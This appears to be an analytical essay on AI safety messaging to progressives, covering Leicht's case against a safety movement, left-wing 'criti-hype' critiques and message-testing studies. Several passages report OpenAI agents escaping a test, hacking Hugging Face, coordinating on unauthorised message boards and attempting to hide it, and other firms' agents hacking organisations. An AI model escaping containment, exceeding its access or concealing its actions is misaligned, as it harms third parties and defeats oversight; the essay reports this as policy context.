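Leicht shares the worry about insincerity. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, published in May 2025, he warned against rushing to rewrite AI policy proposals in Republican language after Donald Trump's return. He argued that political staff see through a sudden conversion, so the group loses its standing as a neutral expert without gaining allies, and that the other party notices too. He was writing about the right, and he thought some of these groups would get a warmer welcome from Democrats. But the warning also applies to an organisation that talks to Republicans about American supremacy and to Democrats about unaccountable billionaires. Leicht doesn't object to new language where the policy really fits it, as he thinks it does on work.

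His case against a movement is broader. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, builds it in roughly these steps:

1. Complicated arguments about loss of control and misuse have not caught on as a political platform. A movement would have to recruit people through grievances they already have, such as lost work, inequality, environmental damage and dislike of technology companies.
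2. People who join a movement commit themselves to specific demands. If the leaders change those demands, members feel betrayed and the movement splits.
3. Useful demands on AI safety have to change, because the technology does. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be stuck with an unworkable goal.
4. Nobody can see the risk of extinction going down. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI safety has no such measure to justify a change of course.
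5. Simpler and more popular causes therefore take the movement over. Politicians can then satisfy it with laws that answer a general wish for AI regulation and do little about catastrophe.

The third step of Leicht's argument is the weakest. A computing threshold goes out of date quickly, but a demand that independent experts test a model before a company uses it could last for years while specialists revise the tests. Leicht would reply that such a general demand lets politicians pick an ineffective version. That is a danger with most laws, and organised supporters can watch for it. The fourth step is also somewhat weaker than when he wrote it. The public can now count incidents such as the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, although a year with few incidents would not prove that the risk had fallen.

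Leicht also thinks a movement would waste two assets safety groups already have. One is public support that looks genuine. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, and he attributes this partly to their belief that the opposition was spontaneous. If the donors who fund safety research had also backed that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed voters' calls as astroturf (a paid campaign posing as a popular one).

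The other asset at risk is expert credibility. Protesters need attention and will sometimes say something reckless, and opponents will attribute it to every organisation with the same funders. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but Leicht points out that this works only when the public can tell the two apart. Humans First, which originated in the Center for AI Safety and quickly turned to "America First", illustrates both problems.

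### The anti-AI "omnicause"

The argument sharpened in March 2026, after Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Leicht (2026), in *Press Play To Continue*, expects moderates in both parties to avoid an idea that unites the populist left and right. He argues that a pause could pass only with the support of almost everyone who has a complaint about AI, a coalition he calls an "anti-AI omnicause". Nearly all the groups worried about jobs, wealth or the environment have bigger lobbies than those worried about catastrophe. So when the coalition has to trade something away, he expects it to give up the provisions that only safety advocates care about, such as limits on what companies develop and use in-house.

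He thinks the result would be worse than no law. A pause needs an international treaty to work, and a treaty takes years, but politicians want a victory before the next election. They would pass a domestic pause and leave the treaty for later. Money, chips and researchers would then move to another country, perhaps one where voters have no say.

Much of this argument depends on the policy being a pause. A partial transparency law is still useful and doesn't drive anyone abroad, and a progressive coalition that wins whistleblower protection but loses independent audits has made some progress. The claim that second best is worst therefore doesn't apply to most of what safety groups asked Democrats for, though the claim about bargaining power does.

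A month later, Leicht (2026), in *Seductive Salience*, extended the argument to publicity. He argues that once voters care strongly about an aspect of AI, policy on it follows their mood about the economy or big business more than the merits. He says crowds are good at stopping things, because the opponents of a moratorium need to agree only that they dislike it, but bad at the exact drafting that frontier rules require. He would therefore keep frontier safety out of public attention for as long as possible and let officials and experts reach a compromise. He admits that the democratic objection "keeps me up, too", but answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term, and the public can judge the results afterwards.

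### "Anti-politics"

McCoy told Transformer that Leicht's view was "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" he saw in the AI safety community. He warned that organised constituencies will shape whatever Congress passes, so if the community stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". According to the article, existential risk already ranked last among the public's worries about AI, so it might need a coalition to reach the agenda.

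This is a good answer to the hope that experts can settle the matter quietly. Later in 2026, in ChinaTalk's interview with Leicht, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the hosts felt that AI's prominence had changed markedly within six months, which left less chance of a quiet settlement. But McCoy's principle also supports Leicht. If organised constituencies shape the law, the best organised shape it most, and a teachers' union has far more members than any AI safety group. McCoy must also assume that his partners will defend frontier rules as their own when a negotiation gets difficult. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media did sign a letter asking for such rules in September 2026, but signing a letter is much easier than giving up a provision that their own members want.

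*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, written by a supporter of a pause, criticizes Leicht on other grounds. Leicht's alternative is transparency first, then independent audits, then narrow interventions to fix whatever the auditors find. The rebuttal asks what happens if they find that a model is too dangerous to build. It also calls his fear oddly specific, because it requires safety advocates to have just enough power to spoil things but not enough to get what they want. It argues that an anti-AI movement is forming anyway, so safety advocates should join and steer it.

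Leicht replied that he too expects the movement to happen. He objects to attaching the issue of catastrophic risk to it, because advocates could easily damage their own reputation without being strong enough to change the direction of a much larger movement. Small groups in big coalitions can find themselves in this position. But he has also conceded that it is rational for advocates to raise the alarm in public if companies appear to oppose every compromise. Industry super PACs were spending heavily against candidates who favour regulation, so many advocates could fairly say that this condition had been met, although Anthropic was funding the other side.

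### Where candour and caution conflict

ControlAI and Leicht both reject a moratorium on data centres. ControlAI supports only policies that address extinction from superintelligence, and it wants a global prohibition instead. Leicht doubts that any government could negotiate such an agreement soon, and thinks a public campaign for one is likely to produce the bad domestic version. ControlAI would correct the progressive campaign by telling the public more about extinction, while Leicht would do so by keeping safety groups out of mass campaigning.

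They differ even more over groups with a narrower cause. Leicht sees Encode as a model because it combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. He wants similar organisations for workers and artists that speak credibly for their own members, and he thinks it would help that outsiders would not see them as mainly AI safety groups. Soares considers messages that avoid the real fear useless at best. He says listeners can detect a hidden motive, and a funder who backed an artists' group chiefly to prevent extinction, without telling anyone, would have one.

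## Why some on the left reject the AI safety case in any wording

Soares, Leicht and McCoy disagree about what to say and to whom, but all three think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many writers and researchers on the left regard that catastrophe as mostly a story the AI industry tells about itself. Reframing the case does little to win them over, because a safety plan for models that might escape human control still assumes such an escape is possible, even if the leaflet promoting the plan is about billionaires.

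### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept and repeat the maker's claims about what a product can do, but call the result terrible instead of wonderful. The British socialist Richard Seymour applied the idea to extinction warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He wrote it in September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Seymour argued that people who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work matters more than anyone else's and deserves unprecedented investment.

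In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru, the founder of DAIR, recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. Musk replied that climate change would not kill everyone. Gebru thinks such warnings carry a coded message that the good guys will bring utopia if they control the machine and anyone else will bring the apocalypse. This would explain why people who fear extinction go on building AI. Seymour says much the same, and points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. OpenAI's founding is probably the best historical evidence for the argument, since the fear helped produce a company that safety groups now want to restrain.

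A warning about AI can attract investors even if the person giving it is sincere. Seymour accepts that Coxon is sincere, and so is Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that would match or exceed people at most tasks. It argues that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages investors to keep paying for computing power and customers to adopt the product. Such talk also gives the US government a reason to race China. In the institute's view, the policy debate then shrinks to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, and engineers become the authorities on hospitals and schools while nurses and parents have to fight for a say.

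Other critics focus on people already hurt by exaggerated claims about AI. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) warns that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, written before the incidents, adds that employers use the threat of replacement to push workers to work harder for less pay. Some companies that said AI had replaced their staff later quietly rehired them. Alex Hanna, a sociologist and co-author of *The AI Con*, was still making this kind of argument in October 2026, telling Hayes (2026) in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* that AI is "leveraged as a cudgel against the working class".

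This last objection is awkward for safety groups that have switched from warning about extinction to warning about job losses. If bosses benefit when workers believe AI can replace them, a campaign warning workers that AI will replace them is criti-hype too.

The argument's main weakness is that a claim can benefit a company and still be true. A vaccine maker, for example, gains from alarm about a real epidemic. The argument can also treat opposite actions as evidence of hype. Gebru told Duran that the companies had been playing up the danger ahead of their stock market listings, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to list. Both may be true, but if selling shares and not selling shares are equally good evidence of hype, neither is strong evidence. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment counts against the idea that alarm distracts readers, but not against AI Now's complaint about money,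 policy and expertise.

### The American Prospect on panic and cartels

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) turned these suspicions into advice for politicians in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine the American Prospect. They argued that Coxon's statement had set off "mass panic", which they considered the worst possible setting for making good policy. In the subtitle, they asked why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws".

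Wimbish and Dayen also suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown for financial reasons, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money so fast. Over one weekend in September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Amodei suggested that the biggest firms should be allowed to coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to regulate themselves, and called this "cartelization". When Amodei said the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI, they took this as a request for taxpayers' money.

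The charge rests on the companies' financial incentives. Each company spends heavily on its next model because it will lose customers if it falls behind. If the three leaders slow down together, they all save money and keep their market positions. They might also write standards that a smaller rival could not afford to meet. Competition law normally forbids such agreements between rivals. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they did not oppose safety talks themselves, and proposed a way to structure them without an exemption.

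The cartel worry is a good one, and supporters of a slowdown should have an answer to it. The obvious answer is for a government to set the terms and outsiders to check them. The financial motive is harder to establish. The timing is weak evidence because alarming disclosures about AI agents were coming out in the same weeks. A company short of cash would also have little reason to postpone a stock market listing, which raises cash, unless it expected investors to balk.

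The argument applies to companies much better than to safety groups. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman 2026), Gebru said that industry leaders were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Two days earlier, on 29 September, executives including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House with Donald Trump, which fits her account well. But that same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies were asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory audits. Companies can also publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers without any agreement among competitors.

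### An agenda without extinction

The left already had its own AI programme. In July 2025, more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan to counter the AI plan that the White House was due to publish days later. The AI Now Institute announced the launch, and DAIR, the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and Friends of the Earth joined.

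The plan's mission statement calls for good jobs, functioning public institutions, online spaces that are safe for children, clean and affordable energy, and relief from technology monopolies. It does not mention extinction, loss of control or frontier models. Its main demand is that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected should decide where AI is used and be free to rule out some technologies altogether. At the launch, the president of National Nurses United objected to the use of patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI, and a campaigner from Memphis blamed data centres for damaging the environment.

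Such a rule, like most limits on automated hiring, applies to whoever installs a system and rarely to its developer. The launch statement also left specific policies to the members' separate campaigns. That made it easy for a climate group and a writers' union to join the same coalition, but it gave a safety group no bill to support.

None of the six safety groups that did most of the outreach to progressives is on the membership list. Economic Security California is, and its campaigning arm was a sponsor of SB 53. So membership did not commit an organisation to rejecting rules for frontier AI, whatever AI Now or DAIR thought of the people proposing them.

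### Leigh Phillips and the wolf

The day after Seymour's essay, Jacobin published a reply to the criti-hype argument, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips concedes to the sceptics that Silicon Valley had already oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom, from the millennium bug to runaway nanotechnology, had come to nothing. But Phillips uses the story of the boy who cried wolf to argue that false alarms are dangerous because people who have heard too many stop looking for real threats.

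He then disputes the claim about self-interest. Many of the people asking for precautions, he writes, are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. He names two examples, neither of which sells chatbots. One is Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks, and the other is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that now concentrates on cyberattacks and other severe dangers. Phillips asks readers to accept only that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics allow, not that human extinction is especially plausible.

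Jacobin's caption to the essay describes the task as a "pincer movement" of labour power and state regulation, without dismissing the dangers as hype or "demonizing whistleblowers as tech bros". The combination makes sense because a union can bargain over what an employer installs and defend a member who speaks out, but only a state can inspect a developer's laboratory or order it to stop. Sanders, whose plan with Greg Casar to ban superintelligence prompted the essay, was trying to combine the same forces.

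Phillips's witnesses support a more modest conclusion than Coxon's. A banking crisis or a wave of cyberattacks could be a catastrophe without threatening human survival. But that conclusion may be enough for the left, since most frontier AI bills address catastrophes of that size. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* took a similar position the same month. The magazine argued that AI clearly risks catastrophic harm, whether or not it causes extinction, and that "ruthless private companies" should not have the power to impose that risk on everyone else.

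### How capable is AI?

Before the summer of 2026, much of the disagreement was about what AI could do. AI Now's chapter cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers in which 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con*, also published in 2025, presents AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. In the spring of 2026, the journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI, for its article *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, that many people in the labour movement saw AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. He said Sanders's remarks about existential risk had been "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

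OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in The Nation, summarised a later investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had used message boards they built without permission to plan the attack and an attempted cover-up. Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own agents had hacked other organisations. After that, nobody could reasonably claim that these systems were too weak to do serious damage on their own.

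In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the break-in. She doesn't dispute what the agents did, but she disputes who was responsible. She thinks talk of rogue machines helps OpenAI by excusing its negligence and making its models look extremely powerful. In November, according to the AI Now Institute, she was still separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommending established risk assessment methods. An AI safety group that asks for independent testing and secure containment could agree with most of this if it left out its claims about extinction.

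Seymour makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that a language model no more has goals than a thermostat does. Researchers may describe its regular behaviour as pursuing a goal because that helps them predict it, but in his view the theory of AI takeover then treats this description as a real cause, one that could generate further goals such as staying switched on. This is a fair warning against loose language, but it may not make anyone safer. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI's models had treated everything between them and a higher score as a problem to solve, and two lawyers it quoted in September said that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior", which thermostats do not do. If software reliably breaks into other people's computers and conceals the fact, the owners have a problem whether or not the software wants anything.

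The incidents gave much less support to the claim about extinction. Futrelle, who thinks the public should be afraid, notes that the agents did not show superhuman intelligence. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, had asked on X what the mechanism for killing literally everyone would be, and a break-in at a software company does not provide one. Not every sceptic softened their position. Gebru told Duran in November that "magical machine gods don't exist". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were indeed not gods, but the attack did not require godlike powers.

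Public Citizen moved further. In 2025, J.B. Branch had spoken for the People's AI Action Plan about harm to workers, consumers and communities. He later wrote in Tech Policy Press that the break-in had "shattered the premise" that existing practices could contain "so-called frontier AI systems".

### Who gains from alarm, and is existing law enough?

Who benefits from alarm about AI depends largely on the remedy that follows. The sceptics will have been right if frightened legislators let the leading companies regulate themselves or exempt them from competition law, but outside audits and liability would cost those companies money. A sceptic can still reasonably ask why Anthropic has helped to fund the campaign for binding rules, and which of those rules it could meet more easily than its competitors. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, adds that self-serving hype can steer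 regulators towards "the wrong fixes" even when they mean to be strict. An official who believes that a machine rebelled may not think to ask who set up the test environment.

The two sides often have different harms in mind when they argue about existing law. Discrimination law already applies to a hiring algorithm that rejects applicants because of their race. Existing law also covers a company that deceives its customers about what a chatbot can do, and what is missing in both cases is mostly enforcement. Existing law is harder to apply to a model that escapes from a laboratory. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally break into a computer, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that intent against a company whose software had acted against its instructions. Lawsuits can follow, but only after the damage is done. Wimbish and Dayen are right that Democrats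 could do a lot without a new statute. They are less convincing on the danger that caused the panic, because enforcing old laws would not by itself require anyone to inspect an unreleased model.

Public Citizen, which has spent decades trying to get existing consumer law enforced, told Congress in its *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26* (2026) that voluntary commitments were not enough for frontier AI. It asked for "safeguards grounded in law, not promises grounded in goodwill". In a Public Citizen statement on the break-in, Branch cited both that incident and the flood of sexual deepfakes from Musk's chatbot, Grok, as reasons not to rely on the industry's promises.

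## Which messages worked in tests?

Many of these disagreements are about how people will react to a message, which researchers can test. Several did between 2022 and 2026, though mostly with the general public and seldom with progressives in particular. They also measured different outcomes, and a message that does best on one can do badly on another.

### Preference, persuasion and mobilisation

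People reveal a preference when they pick one of several messages. Persuasion is the difference between what someone thinks after seeing a message and what they would have thought without it. Mobilisation means getting someone to act, for instance by phoning a legislator or voting on the issue.

Imagine that a pollster assigns people at random to read a message about jobs, a message about extinction, or nothing. The pollster asks whether they support mandatory safety testing and then counts how many phone their representative. Another group reads both messages and picks the better one. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

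| | No message | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked as the better message | n/a | 65% | 35% |
| Support mandatory safety testing | 75% | 76% | 81% |
| Phone their representative | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Far more people prefer the jobs message, but it changes few minds, perhaps because the people it appeals to already wanted safety testing. The extinction message gives some people who didn't already want testing a new reason to support it. On phone calls, the jobs message is ahead by two people in every thousand. The pollster would need roughly 43,000 people in each group to have a good chance of telling that gap from luck, which helps explain why most tests measure only preference or persuasion.

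Democrats need less persuading than most people that AI should be regulated. In February and March 2026, 77% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 53% of Republicans, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). But AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a polling firm that works for Democrats, although it had gained more importance than any other issue over the previous year. Messages to Democrats can probably achieve more by making AI a higher priority than by arguing for regulation.

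### How people chose between jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues report a Seismic Foundation test that measured which messages people preferred. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took the test through five online survey panels, and the researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

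The researchers used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), a form of best-worst scaling. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling. If the researchers had asked for ratings out of ten instead, a respondent could have given every message the same high score.

The amount of data is easy to work out:

- 1,063 people × 15 rounds = 15,945 sets of four messages
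- 15,945 sets × 4 messages = 63,780 appearances
- 63,780 appearances ÷ 18 messages = about 3,543 appearances per message

The simplest MaxDiff score is the number of times people chose a message as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. In an invented example, a jobs message appears 3,543 times, and people choose it as best 1,300 times and as worst 591 times. Its score is (1,300 − 591) ÷ 3,543, or about 0.20. An extinction message that appears equally often, and that people choose as best 600 times and as worst 1,309 times, scores about −0.20. If everyone chose at random, each message would be chosen about 886 times as best and 886 times as worst, for a score of about zero.

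People pick one best and one worst message from every set, so the 18 scores average about zero and one message's score can rise only if others fall. A low score therefore means that people liked the other messages better. The scores don't measure whether a message put anyone off or would have changed their opinion.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. The three messages about children scored similarly, so exact wording seems to matter less on that theme. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People tended to choose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. Most demographic groups ranked it last or second to last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

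Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could greatly lower its average. A mental health message about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real did so badly that the theme's average would have been about zero without it. Clumsy wording could also have lowered the average for existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the style.

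Messages about extinction did poorly, but not all messages about catastrophe did. Those about weapons of mass destruction, one of the dangers SB 53 covers, did better than messages about inequality, which seems a much more natural theme for progressives. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss no other difference by 2024 vote and do not single out Harris voters. People aged 25 to 34 responded more strongly to inequality than to any other theme.

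The foundation's earlier survey of five countries offers a better clue about progressives. The researchers grouped respondents by attitude and called one group "World Guardians". They are fairly affluent, slightly older than average and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. About 60% of them think AI has too little regulation, the highest share of any group. They worry about future generations and about AI in war and politics, but feel that their own jobs are fairly safe. A message that AI will take their jobs may therefore be a poor choice for them, even though jobs tested best overall. Trippenbach and colleagues do not report how this group would rank the 18 messages.

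The test also measured mobilisation only by asking respondents to predict whether they would take action, and nobody checked whether they later signed or phoned. Jobs, the winning theme, might produce fewer phone calls than its score suggests, because the foundation's focus groups rarely saw jobs as a political matter.

### Do extinction warnings change minds?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi measured persuasion in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced each sample for ideology and gender. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

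In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated different harms on one or more of these questions: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

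The table shows the effects of reading about existential risk. The last column shows how often a result at least that large would occur if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
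| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

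Only one of the bottom seven rows is negative, whereas most should be if extinction warnings distracted people from present harms. In that row, from May, people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The clearest effect on present harms was in the opposite direction, since in February the warnings also made people see AI as more capable of causing them.

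The effects are small. A change of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale, though it took only five headlines to produce. The effects also concern what people thought AI could do, which differs somewhat from fear and even more from support for a law. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether some participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the ratings. It reports averages for all participants, with no separate figures for liberals.

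The result is mildly reassuring for safety groups courting progressives. Mentioning extinction to people worried about biased hiring software probably won't make them care less about the software. Gilardi made a similar point in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But participants in all the groups, including people who had just read about existential risk, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, which agrees with the Seismic Foundation's ranking. Warnings about extinction still change some opinions, although the subject is less convincing.

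A small pilot that Noah C. Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum found effects in the same direction. Participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about those risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation, including 32% who were much more supportive. These numbers look far more impressive than Hoes and Gilardi's, but participants were reporting their own changes in opinion and could easily guess which answer the experimenter would like. Comparing participants with a group that had read nothing would be a better test.

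### A real incident made catastrophe believable

Focus groups tested whether a campaigner can begin with familiar problems and then move on to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows where their reactions to a script improve or worsen.

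The script that worked with all of these groups had four parts:

1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children, lost privacy and the sense that AI is dehumanising.
2. An account of how an OpenAI model escaped from a test, hacked Hugging Face and behaved deceptively.
3. Future dangers, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI becomes a threat to humans by itself.
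4. Government action, including federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" for a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, and freedom for states to act if Congress does nothing. The script also called for giving citizens more say over data centres.

The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals in the room found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Writers such as Seymour treat such warnings as advertising, so quoting chief executives may hurt a safety group less with ordinary Democrats than with readers of Jacobin.

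For its August test, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says participants stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. This fits the Seismic Foundation's theory that people need a reference point, although here it was an escaped frontier model rather than a child or a job.

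But the firm changed other things too. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users did not think it applied to them, and added the argument about dehumanisation, which did better, especially with liberals. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. The improvement could have come partly from these changes, or from having different participants. Engagious also does not describe a version that began with the break-in or with catastrophe. The firm expected from the start that a speaker would need to win credibility on present problems first, and it wrote the script that way. The groups show that this order can work, but not whether it works better than another.

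Engagious does not say how many people took part, give dial scores or name a client. The firm refines business and issue-advocacy messages for its clients, according to its *Swing Voter Project*. It calls one of its scripts "pro-safety" and the other the "opposition", so the sponsor was probably a supporter of AI regulation. This is a reason for some caution about its finding that the opposition's arguments were weak. In the opposition script, AI would bring medical breakthroughs, abundant food and infinitely patient tutors for children. An industry super PAC would be more likely to talk about China, and some of the conservative men were already worried that American rules would not bind China.

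Perhaps the most useful finding for a lobbyist, from July, is that participants supported all six government measures whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. If a group only needs voters to approve of a bill, it may not have to convince them of the risk of extinction. But Leicht's objection still applies, because a voter who supports incident reports without understanding what they are for has little reason to protest when a politician trades them away.

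Some liberals suspected that companies would flout AI rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. With this audience, campaigners may need to spend less time explaining why AI is dangerous and more time explaining who would inspect the companies and what would happen to one that lied.

### Big Tech accountability and the populist videos

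None of the Seismic Foundation's six themes was Big Tech accountability or whistleblower protection, the frames that safety groups could fit most closely to their actual policies. The nearest theme, inequality, did poorly, but it is a weak substitute for these frames. Someone who doesn't care who gets the money from AI could still be angry that a company is free to release a product it hasn't tested properly.

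Polls suggest that progressives would like a message about holding companies accountable for AI, but they don't measure whether it would change what anyone thinks or does. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust technology companies a lot or somewhat to do the right thing with AI. In the Blue Rose Research polls, 88% of Harris voters agreed that the country is rigged for the elite, compared with 67% of swing voters and 41% of Trump voters. Among Harris voters, 64% wanted to limit the profits companies make from AI and hold those companies financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates.

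Blue Rose Research also ran experiments, which come closer to answering this question. The firm generally shows people real messages and advertisements in a survey and estimates the effect on their opinions, according to *Republicans Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026* (2025), a memo from the DCCC, the campaign arm of House Democrats. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the firm tested more than 1,000 social-media-style videos on many subjects. Those it classed as "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

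In the example it gives, a speaker warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years while giant corporations keep the profits. The speaker then proposes guaranteeing a new job, an income of up to $250,000, health care and housing to anyone who loses their job to AI, paid for by corporations and billionaires.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a technology think tank that objects to what it calls anti-business populism, argued that the project's 75% figure has no credible basis, that its poll questions set up false choices between workers and companies, and that the project was a search for rhetoric that helps Democrats. The last charge is true, and Blue Rose Research does not hide it. The complaint about the questions is also fair. One question offered a choice between helping workers who lose their jobs and letting companies profit while eliminating jobs, and few people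 of any party would readily pick the second.

The video experiments measured support for Democrats after people had watched a video, so loaded questions don't explain their results. But a safety group would have trouble applying them. The sample video combines blame for corporations, a frightening forecast and an extraordinarily generous benefit, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Viewers might have just liked the free health care. Those who became more likely to vote for a Democrat also didn't necessarily form an opinion on safety plans or audits, which the video doesn't mention. The firm even advises Democrats that talking about policy details, timelines and regulation misses the point for voters, and those are the things AI safety groups lobby about.

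These experiments give a Democratic candidate a reason to attack AI companies, but a safety group can't learn from them whether the attack will produce the laws it wants. None of the tests described here included a message about whistleblowers.

### Advice that pushes catastrophe into the background

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested messages about power. Its advice is for public-interest advocates and, in its latest toolkit, for "progressive movements". The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends explaining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, pointing out that it has no human awareness, and showing the people involved at every stage. It also suggests saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases, and presenting AI as a matter of justice and of control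 by a few powerful companies.

The recommendations appeared in March 2026, but most of the survey evidence is much older. The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The first began before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing, then measured their understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm. This is a sound way to measure persuasion, and the samples were large.

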